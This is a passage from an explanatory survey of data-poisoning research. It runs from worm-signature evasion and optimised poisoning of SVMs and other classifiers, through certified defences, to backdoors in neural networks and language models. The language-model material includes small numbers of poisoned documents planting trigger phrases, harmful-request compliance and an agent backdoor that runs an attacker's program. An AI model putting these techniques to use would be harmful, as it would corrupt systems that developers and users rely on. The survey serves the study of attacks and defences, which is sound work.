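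In another version, every copy contains all 400 strings until the defender publishes a signature. The worm then drops one string and evades the signature completely. When the defender collects a new sample and updates the signature, the worm drops the next string. Newsome and colleagues simulated this with a million vulnerable computers and a defender monitoring 1,000 addresses. The worm scans addresses at random, so it reaches about 1,000 vulnerable computers for each sample the defender collects. If the defender needs five samples, Polygraph stops an ordinary worm of this kind after 4,990 infections, or about 0.5% of the vulnerable computers. If the defender needs 400 samples, the worm infects 330,000. The simulation assumes that every updated signature reaches all the firewalls instantly, so a real defender would probably do worse.

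Polygraph can also produce a signature that works more like a spam filter. It scores each string by how much more often it occurs in suspicious traffic than in innocuous traffic, multiplies the scores of the strings it finds, and blocks traffic whose combined score exceeds a threshold. Red herrings don't defeat this signature, but Newsome and colleagues found an attack that does. The attacker chooses strings that tend to occur together in a small share of legitimate requests and puts a few of them in each copy of the worm.

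Suppose there are ten such strings, each found in 5% of innocuous traffic, and each copy of the worm contains three. Each string then occurs in 30% of the worm samples and gets a score of 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. A legitimate request with all ten scores $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. A copy of the worm gets $6^3 = 216$ from these strings, multiplied by the score of the bytes it needs. Unless those bytes are rarer than about one in 280,000 innocuous requests, the legitimate request scores at least as high as the worm. The defender must either block a class of legitimate requests or let the worm through, and collecting more samples does not help. Newsome and colleagues also suggested using this attack on spam filters, for instance with words typical of job offers, but did not test it on one.

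Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, exploited how Polygraph gets its labels. A typical detector treats all traffic from a computer as suspicious once that computer starts scanning the network. In their attack, the worm sends a fake message that exploits nothing along with each copy of itself, and the detector labels both as worm traffic.

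Polygraph groups similar samples to separate worms from accidental noise, and the fake messages exploit this. Each fake shares some random strings with the worm copy it accompanies but lacks the bytes that all the copies have in common. The random strings almost never occur in normal traffic, so they seem like an excellent signature, and Polygraph tends to group each copy with its fake instead of with other copies. The resulting signature matches that pair but no later copy of the worm.

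To defeat the scoring signature as well, the fakes contain overlapping fragments of a string found in many legitimate requests, such as "Firefox/0.10.1". Polygraph scores each fragment separately, so a request from that version of the browser gets points for all of them. In one test, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also blocked 11.74% of legitimate requests. Raising it further let every copy of the worm through.

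Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate a suspicious pool in which 80% of the samples were ordinary noise. Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version, because the original was not public, and tried to defeat it with a pool that was 50% fakes, or one fake for each copy of the worm. The scoring signature failed in at least 90% of trials. All three kinds of signature that Polygraph can produce failed together in only 44% of trials with one set of strings and 20% with another. With two fakes per copy, these figures rose to 62% and 85%.

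The two groups disagreed about the remedy. Newsome and colleagues argued that a defender could keep the fakes out by running the vulnerable software and checking whether a message really exploits it. Similar analysis could show which bytes the exploit needs and so expose the red herrings. Perdisci and colleagues objected that such monitoring mostly covers applications and does not work against worms that attack the operating system.

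### Sentiment analysis

These attacks depend on the victim's system using the attacker's data largely unchanged. In many applications, developers first clean the data, label it and choose features, and any of these steps might remove or weaken the poison. Newell, Potharaju and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practicality of Integrity Attacks on Document-Level Sentiment Analysis*, studied this problem in software that classifies opinions in text as positive or negative, which companies and political campaigns use to track what people think of them. Earlier researchers had relied on synthetic or already processed data. Newell and colleagues found that existing attacks had to be modified to survive the victim's data preparation, and their modified attacks reduced accuracy on two Twitter datasets and one Android dataset.

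## Choosing the most damaging training points by optimisation

Nelson and colleagues designed the dictionary attack by studying SpamBayes's formulas and noticing that every extra word helped the attacker. Few learning algorithms are simple enough to analyse this way, so researchers began to treat the poisoned training points as unknown numbers and have a computer search for the values that do the most damage.

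### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The search has a training run inside it, because the attacker can't tell how harmful a false example is without knowing which model the learner would produce from it. In symbols, the attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat\theta) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(D \cup D_p,\ \theta)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, in which the learner finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest loss on the clean examples $D$ and the poison $D_p$ together. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses $D_p$ so that those parameters have the highest possible loss on $D_{\text{val}}$, a set of clean examples kept out of training. This is a *bilevel* problem. Testing each candidate $D_p$ would take a new training run, and a single poisoned image may have hundreds of pixels to choose.

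The midpoint classifier is simple enough to solve by hand. It starts with 100 lower-class points at −1 and 100 upper-class points at +1. If the attacker adds one point at position $x$, labelled lower class, the lower mean becomes $(x-100)/101$ and the threshold becomes

$$t = \frac{x+1}{202}$$

Moving the false point one unit to the right therefore moves the threshold by 1/202, or about 0.005. The attacker can't see this progress in the test error, which stays at zero on held-out points at −1 and +1 until $x$ passes 201 and then jumps to 50%. Attackers usually maximise a loss that rises gradually instead, such as the *hinge loss*, $\max(0,\ 1 - y s)$. Here $y$ is +1 for the upper class and −1 for the lower, and $s$ is the classifier's score, which in this example is the point's position minus the threshold. A point on the correct side by at least 1 has no loss, and a misclassified point has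 a loss of at least 1.

| Position of the false point | Threshold | Average hinge loss on held-out points | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 202 | 1.005 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 302 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 50% |

From −1 onward, the loss rises by 1/404 for every unit the point moves to the right. An attacker who follows this slope uphill, a method called gradient ascent, will keep moving the point until stopped by an outside limit, such as the range of valid inputs or a filter that rejects outliers.

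### The gradient through a support vector machine

A *support vector machine* (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves a wide margin on each side. The boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, which are the training points on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary. No simple formula gives the boundary as a function of one training point, so an attacker can't calculate the slope as directly as for the midpoint classifier.

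In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) found a way to calculate the gradient of the held-out loss with respect to the poison point's position. In a trained SVM, some points lie exactly on the edge of the margin, and they must stay there if the poison point moves a tiny distance and the SVM retrains. This condition gives a set of linear equations, whose solution is the rate at which the boundary shifts as the poison point moves. The attacker gets the gradient by combining this rate with the rate at which the held-out loss changes as the boundary shifts.

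The attacker copies a genuine example and flips the copy's label. The attacker then moves the copy a short distance along the gradient, updates the SVM, computes the new gradient, and repeats until the held-out loss stops rising. The steps must be small because the equations for the gradient hold only while the same points stay on the margin. The search can also stop at a local maximum, and from a bad starting point the poisoned example can stop being a support vector and lose all its influence.

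In the main experiment, the SVM was trained on 100 images from the MNIST collection to tell two handwritten digits apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0). In the runs that Biggio and colleagues present, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than flipping one label did. Optimisation also straightened the foot of a 7 falsely labelled "1" until it looked more like a 1, which made the false label less obvious than it was on the original image.

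The attacker in this experiment knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and chooses the label. Biggio and colleagues concede that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, and suggest that a real attacker could use similar data instead. They also call the assumption that the attacker controls the labels an important practical limitation. An attacker may also be unable to produce a real email or file with the computed features. These obstacles are serious for a contributor, but a host already has the training data and can write any numbers into it.

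### Extending the method to other models

Many systems choose a limited set of features before or during training, and an attacker can target that choice. One method, LASSO, fits a linear model with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so drops those features. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) describes attacks on LASSO and two related methods in a detector of malicious PDF files. The detector learned from counts of 114 keywords in each of 300 files. Adding 75 poisoned files, which made up 20% of the resulting training set, raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20%.

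Much less poison was needed to disrupt the choice of features. With less than 5% poison, or about 15 files, LASSO's top-ranked features overlapped with its original choice hardly more than a random selection would. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the attacker can control feature selection almost at will. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they chose the poison to maximise errors and did not try to make the detector select particular features.

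The attack worked about as well when the attacker had a different sample of 300 files instead of the real training set, which supports Biggio and colleagues' suggestion about similar data. However, *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) shows in theory that knowing the training data gives the attacker an advantage in some feature-selection problems.

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) puts the two-level problem in a general form and solves it for a family of learners that includes SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. At the lowest training loss, the slopes of the loss are all zero, or in balance with any constraints on the parameters. Replacing "the learner minimises the loss" with these conditions, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, leaves a one-level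 problem with extra equations. The method requires a convex training loss, which has no false minima. It also requires data that the attacker can change by small amounts, so it doesn't cover flipping labels from one class to another.

Mei and Zhu's attacker alters existing training examples and tries to keep the changes small. In one case, the attacker wants to hide a warming trend in the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 records falls by 0.1 days a year. If the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes, the best attack is subtle. It takes five days off the figure for 1900, adds five to the figure for 2000, and changes the figures in between by proportionately less. If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters a single record, but by about 170 days, which anyone who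 plotted the data would notice.

In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted *influence functions*, a tool from statistics for estimating how a fitted model responds to a change in one data point. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, explain how to use them for poisoning. With $n$ training points in all, the trained parameters respond to a movement of the poison point $x$ at the rate

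$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial x} = -\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2\, \text{loss}(\hat\theta, x, y)}{\partial\theta\, \partial x}$$

The last factor measures how much the poison point's gradient changes as the point moves. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how firmly the whole training set holds the parameters in place. (Koh and colleagues leave out the $1/n$, which affects only the length of the attacker's steps.) For the lower mean in the midpoint classifier, the last factor is −1, $H$ is 1 and $n$ is 101. The mean therefore moves by 1/101 for each unit the poison point moves, and the threshold moves by half that, which matches the 1/202 found above.

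The Hessian of a spam filter with 5,116 word counts as inputs has 26 million entries, so inverting it directly takes a lot of computation. Koh and Liang used methods that only multiply the Hessian by vectors and never write it out. They used the resulting attack to make a dog-versus-fish classifier misclassify particular test images.

These methods all assume that training has reached an exact optimum. Neural networks usually stop short of one, and their equations are too large to solve this way. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) worked through the training run itself instead. Training is a chain of small updates, so an attacker can trace the effect of the data on the final weights back through the chain, one update at a time. This requires the weights at every step, which would take too much memory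 to store, so the *back-gradient* method recovers them by running the updates in reverse. In the SGD example at the start, ten false points brought the lower class's mean to 0, and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moved $m$ from −1 to −0.9. An attacker who has stored only the −0.9 can recover the −1 by solving $m - 0.1m = -0.9$.

Muñoz-González and colleagues developed the first poisoning attack that could optimise examples directly against a neural network, without a simpler substitute model. They also extended the two-level problem from two classes to many, where an attacker may want one specific wrong answer. They found that poison designed for one learning algorithm can damage another.

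### A limit that no learner can beat

A better learning algorithm might resist all of these attacks, but only up to the limit mentioned earlier. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that once the malicious share of the training data reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$, however much data and computing power it has. For an error of 10%, that share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

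The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose that 90% of spam is of an obvious kind. In situation A, the other 10% consists of fake invoices, and newsletters are legitimate. In situation B, it consists of newsletters, and invoices are legitimate. The filter trains on 1,100 emails with the label "spam":

| | Obvious spam | Invoices | Newsletters |
|---|---|---|---|
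| Situation A | 900 genuine | 100 genuine | 100 from the attacker |
| Situation B | 900 genuine | 100 from the attacker | 100 genuine |

The attacker does the same with the 1,100 emails labelled legitimate, so those also contain 100 invoices and 100 newsletters in both situations. This makes the two training sets indistinguishable. A filter that accepts invoices misses 10% of the spam in situation A, and one that rejects them blocks 10% of the legitimate mail in situation B. The attacker has written one email for every ten clean ones. In general, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is the number of malicious examples divided by the number of clean ones.

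This rules out a guarantee for every possible situation. A defender who already knows that newsletters are legitimate can do better. So can a filter that makes random choices. If it blocks each invoice and each newsletter with a probability of one half, its average error is 5% in both situations. Kearns and Li remarked that their results also hold for classifiers of this kind, but this example shows that the limit above does not. In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that random choices can at best halve that limit. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that a learner can in general get arbitrarily close to half the limit with a reasonable number of examples.

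Blanc also considers an attacker who can choose a share $\eta$ of the clean examples and replace them, as an intruder in storage or a host could. For a learner that must work on every distribution of inputs, the lowest error it can guarantee is $2\eta$ if it is deterministic and $1.5\eta$ if it is randomised. Accidental errors are far less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can still learn to any desired accuracy when labels are wrong at random, provided the error rate is below one half.

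Biggio and colleagues added one poisoned image to 100 clean ones, which corresponds to a limit of only 1%, far below the 15–20% error they observed. This suggests that most of the damage came from a weakness of the ordinary SVM that a defender might be able to fix.

### Removing outliers

An obvious fix is *data sanitisation*, which means removing suspicious examples before training. An approver could do this before signing a training set. RONI, described earlier, measures how each new email affects a filter's accuracy, but most sanitisation methods remove examples that look different from the rest.

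Testing a filter against known attacks leaves open the possibility that a cleverer attack would get through. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated a limit on the damage that any attack could do. Suppose the filter accepts only examples from a set $F$, and the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ poisoned examples for every clean one. For any parameters $\theta$, let

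$$U(\theta) = \text{average clean loss at } \theta \;+\; \varepsilon \times \text{highest loss at } \theta \text{ of any example in } F$$

The learner chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. That total, divided by the number of clean examples, can't exceed $U(\theta)$ for any $\theta$, because the learner could have chosen that $\theta$ instead. Losses are never negative, so the average loss on the clean examples alone can't exceed $U(\theta)$ either. Finding one $\theta$ with a small $U(\theta)$ therefore limits the clean loss that any attack passing the filter can cause.

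In the earlier example with points at −1 and +1, the learner now chooses the threshold with the lowest hinge loss. The filter rejects any point more than 2 units from the true centre of its class, so the most harmful lower-class point an attacker can add is at +1. With the threshold at 0, the clean points have no loss and this false point has a loss of 2. If the attacker adds three points for every hundred clean ones, $U$ is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. Each misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so no attack can make the learner misclassify more than 6% of the clean points. Without the filter, there would be no such limit, because the attacker could make the loss of a false point as large as they liked.

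Steinhardt and colleagues' certificates hold only if the training set is large enough for training and test loss to be similar and the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. The loss must also be convex, which excludes neural networks. Calculating a certificate requires clean data, so they recommend the method for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

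The first test used an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class. It rejects examples that are too far from their own class's centre, and also examples that are too far along the line joining the two centres. On 13,007 MNIST images of 1s and 7s, with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, none of the attacks tested raised an SVM's error above 4%, and the certified limit was 7%. The Kearns–Li limit for this ratio is 30%, but it doesn't apply to a defender who knows the true centres. IMDB film reviews were much easier to attack. Three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%, apparently because the 89,527 different words gave the attacker so many harmless-looking ways to change a review.

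In practice, defenders have to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. For the 1s and 7s, using estimated centres made little difference with up to 5 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. With 30, the error rose to 40%. The attacker had placed most of the poison in one spot, which shifted the estimated centre and tilted the line between the two centres. The filter then accepted points it should have rejected.

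In the tests with the ideal filter, ordinary gradient ascent did less damage than the new attack, probably because it got stuck at local optima. Mei and Zhu had described their SVM attack as a convex problem, which would have ruled out getting stuck in this way, but they told Steinhardt and colleagues that this description was incorrect.

### Getting past the filters

Koh and colleagues then tested whether an attacker with only three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones could get past filters of the kind that defenders actually use. Each of their five filters removes the most suspicious 5% of each class:

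| Filter | What it removes | How the attack avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Puts many poisoned examples close together |
| Singular values | Examples that don't fit the data's main directions of variation | Uses a cluster large enough to affect those directions |
| Training loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Uses a cluster large enough for the model to fit |
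| Distance | Examples far from the centre of their class | Searches only within the permitted distance |
| Slab | Examples too far along the line between the class centres | Searches only within the permitted band |

The ten false points at +10 in the midpoint example would pass the nearest-neighbour filter, because each has nine neighbours at a distance of zero. The distance filter would probably remove them.

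Clustering the poisoned points does little to weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, copies of two distinct points, one in each class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could. The proof assumes a fixed filter whose accepted region for each class is convex, meaning it has no holes or dents. Removing duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

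Influence functions were too slow for the IMDB reviews, so Koh and colleagues developed a faster attack. The attacker first chooses a bad model, the *decoy*, and then looks for poison that would make training produce it. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples must add up to zero. In the midpoint classifier, an attacker who wants a lower mean of 0 needs poison whose gradients at that mean add up to −100, to cancel the +100 from the 100 genuine points. The ten points at +10 do this, and so would one point at +100. The attacker can work this out without retraining the model for each candidate.

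The best attacks raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews, whichever of the five filters the defender used. None of the older attacks tested got past the filters. On MNIST 1s and 7s, the influence-function attack had almost no effect with this much poisoned data. Biggio and colleagues found a much larger effect on the same pair of digits, but they used 100 training images and no filter. A model's vulnerability evidently depends a great deal on the dataset.

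The attacker in these tests knows the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The filters are purely automatic. A poisoned email is a list of word counts that may not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a person might well notice something odd. However, nobody can read every example in a large dataset.

### Certified defences since 2018

Later researchers have mostly tried to limit the effect of poison without having to recognise it. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists several such methods, including training on heavily altered copies of the data, limiting the size of gradients, and combining the predictions of many models.

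The last of these can give a guarantee that is easy to check. Deep partition aggregation, which *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) builds on, divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. Suppose that 70 of 100 models classify an email as spam and 30 as legitimate. Each poisoned example goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. Nineteen poisoned examples could reduce the majority to 51 against 49 but not overturn it, whatever they contained. The defender doesn't need to assume that poison looks unusual. However, each model learns from only a hundredth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate.

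*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives worst-case guarantees for a single model trained by gradient descent. It calculates a range that must contain the model's parameters whatever the attacker does. In the SGD example, suppose a filter confines the ten false points to positions between −3 and +1. After the first step, $m$ must be between −1.018 and −0.982. The next step starts from that whole range instead of a single value, and so on to the end of training. The ranges tend to widen, so such a method may fail to certify a safe model. The guarantee assumes the attacker knows everything about the training run, including the starting weights. The method could be combined with voting.

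Exact certification avoids false alarms as well as false assurances. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method of this kind for unmodified training. It expresses the training run and the attacker's options as one optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can prove that they have found the worst possible attack, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Like the other certificates, this one is valid only if the learner follows the stated training procedure, and a host could run a different one.

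A bank might want to know how much of its training data a loan applicant would have to corrupt to get one application approved. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that this kind of question is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which are simple models, so no known algorithm answers it efficiently in every case. The paper instead gives methods for calculating lower and upper bounds on the amount of corruption needed. If the lower bound is high enough, the bank can trust the decision without knowing the exact figure.

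## Poisoning neural networks and language models

Most of the optimised attacks on spam filters and digit classifiers were meant to raise the test error, which a company that tests its models would probably notice. From 2017 onward, researchers working on neural networks concentrated on attacks that leave the test error almost unchanged and plant one specific behaviour. A *backdoor* makes a model misbehave whenever its input contains a *trigger* the attacker chose, such as a sticker or an odd phrase. Other attacks need no trigger and make the model misclassify one particular input. Ordinary test sets contain neither the trigger nor that input, so the model passes the tests.

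### A backdoor from a dishonest trainer

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied outsourced training by a dishonest host, whose backdoored model must pass a check on the customer's private test set. The customer fixes the architecture, but the host can change everything else, including the data, the learning rate and the weights.

The midpoint classifier can show why the test set reveals nothing. Suppose each point has a position $x$ and a mark $t$, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The classifier computes the score

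$$s = x - b + v\,t$$

and assigns the point to the upper class if the score is positive. Here $b$ is the threshold and $v$ is the weight on the mark. In clean data $t$ is always 0, so $v$ has no effect. The attacker adds lower-class points that carry the mark and labels them upper class. Training fits them by raising $v$, while the clean points keep $b$ close to 0. Once $v$ exceeds 1, any marked point at −1 ends up in the upper class, and the classifier still gets every unmarked point right.

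A neural network has no ready-made input for a trigger, but it can learn to detect one. Gu and colleagues used a bright pixel as the trigger, placed in a corner of handwritten-digit images that is otherwise always dark, and tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's answer for more than 99.9% of the images with the trigger. Some filters in its first layer learned to respond specifically to the trigger. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, which is a large share compared with later attacks.

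A yellow square the size of a Post-it note caused a poisoned detector for American traffic signs to classify 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The detector's accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on unpoisoned data. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the poisoned detector classified a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

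The backdoor also partly survived when a user retrained the network's final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. If the attacker multiplied certain weights by 20 before handing over the original network, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

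Only a host can change weights directly or adjust the training settings, as Gu and colleagues had to do in some of their digit attacks. Their other digit attacks relied on mislabelled images, which a contributor who controls the labels could in principle supply.

### Backdoors from a few added images

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that such a contributor needs very few images and doesn't need to know the model or see the rest of the training data. They attacked face-recognition models like those a company might use to control who enters a building. The training set had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

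One attack used a single photograph of the attacker as its trigger. Five slightly noisy copies in the training set, labelled with the name of an authorised employee, were enough to make the model identify new noisy copies as that employee. Large networks can fit almost every training example, including a few odd ones, and the new copies closely resembled the five used in training.

In another attack, the trigger was a pair of purple sunglasses. The attacker added 57 training images of different people wearing them, all labelled as the same employee. The images had only the sunglasses in common, and the model then identified more than 90% of images with the sunglasses as that employee. The attack worked even when the sunglasses were faint (20% opacity) in the training images and solid when the attacker used them.

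The poisoning rates were about 0.0008% and 0.01%, but these figures understate how concentrated the poison was. The dataset averages about 470 images per person, so 57 false images would be roughly 11% of those labelled with a typical employee's name.

Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider on the team that collects and labels the data. An insider who acts before the dataset is approved is in the same position as a contributor. A careful reviewer might still notice that the faces don't match the name.

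### Clean-label attacks

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues removed that clue in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). In an image classifier, the layers before the last one convert an image into a list of numbers, called its *features*, and the last layer draws a boundary between the classes based on those features. Two images can look quite different to a person and still have almost the same features.

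Suppose the attacker wants the model to mistake one particular picture of a fish, $t$, for a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture of a dog, $b$, and looks for the image $x$ that minimises

$$\|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

where $f$ gives an image's features. The first term pulls the features toward those of the fish, and the second keeps the pixels close to those of the dog. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance. A reviewer sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". To fit this example, training moves the boundary so that the poisoned image is on the dog side, and the fish, which has nearly the same features, usually ends up there too.

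The researchers tested this by training only the last layer of a network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. A single poisoned image, less than 0.06% of the training set, succeeded in all 1,099 trials. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, so a defence like RONI, which rejects examples that reduce accuracy, would be of little use. The attack succeeded every time partly because the training set was small. The last layer had 2,048 weights to adjust for 1,801 examples, so it could fit every one of them.

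When all the layers are trained, the earlier ones can learn to separate the poison from the target, and a single poisoned image is no longer enough. In this setting, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded about 60% of the time in getting a bird classified as a dog. These experiments started from a pretrained network. *MetaPoison* (2020) demonstrated the first successful clean-label attack on networks trained from scratch, using an approximate solution to the two-level problem described in the previous section.

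A contributor can carry out a clean-label attack, for instance by leaving images on the web for a data collector to find. But the attacker must have the target image in advance and know how the network computes features. An attacker can realistically know the latter when the victim builds on a public network, as many developers do.

### How much depended on the test set-up

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, first reproduced four attacks under conditions close to those of the original papers. They then tested these and two newer attacks on a common benchmark, with standard networks, randomly chosen targets and a strict limit on how far the attacker could change any pixel. The attacker controlled 1% of the training images. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs:

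| Attack | Original conditions | Last layer only, attacker knows the network | Last layer only, unknown network | Whole network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
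| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26% |

Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which is routine in practice, reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%. Showing the trained model a mirror image of the target reduced the rate to 7%. Some of the supposedly clean images were also visibly damaged, including one of an unrecognisable cat.

On a second image collection, bullseye polytope succeeded every time when the attacker knew the network, so the benchmark doesn't show that poisoning is harmless. A host always knows the network, while a contributor often has to guess.

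Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poisoning rate at 1%. The attacks' success rates changed with no consistent trend, so they concluded that the poisoning rate alone is a poor measure of an attacker's budget. This limitation became much more important for language models, whose training sets are enormous.

### About 250 documents

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Most of this text comes from the web, so anyone who publishes a web page could contribute to it. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

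Earlier experimenters had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

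Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The poison was meant to make the trained model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The experimenters chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning. They gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the continuations, which rises as text becomes more random. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated.

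With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, as these approximate figures from a chart published by Anthropic show:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
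| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same point in training at all four model sizes.

The classifier with marked points gives some intuition for this. With the hinge loss, each poisoned example raises $v$ by $\eta/B$, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Unmarked examples never change $v$, because their $t$ is 0. If the learning rate is 0.05 and each batch has ten examples, 100 poisoned examples raise $v$ to 0.5, which isn't enough to move a marked point from −1 across the threshold. With 250, $v$ reaches 1.25, which is enough whether there are ten thousand clean examples or ten million. A language model is more complicated, because clean text also affects the weights that a backdoor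 uses.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in one batch was less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

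The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data so that Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, would comply with harmful requests containing the trigger. Using 100 times as much clean data made little difference. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language-switching backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

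The study leaves open whether the result holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour. It also doesn't show that these backdoors survive the training developers normally do after pretraining. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers reduced its success rate to nearly zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer can't prepare them for a behaviour nobody suspects.

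Anthropic argues that the finding is less useful to attackers than it may seem, because their main difficulty is getting any text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

### From gibberish to commands

Attackers can get malicious text into training data by buying expired web domains. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that doesn't require owning a website, in which the attacker posts as an ordinary contributor through public discussion interfaces on other people's sites. Developers filter and clean web text before training on it, so the researchers devised a method, HalfLife, to estimate how much malicious text would survive. They conclude that this route is feasible.

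Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested more dangerous behaviour and a realistic sequence of later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

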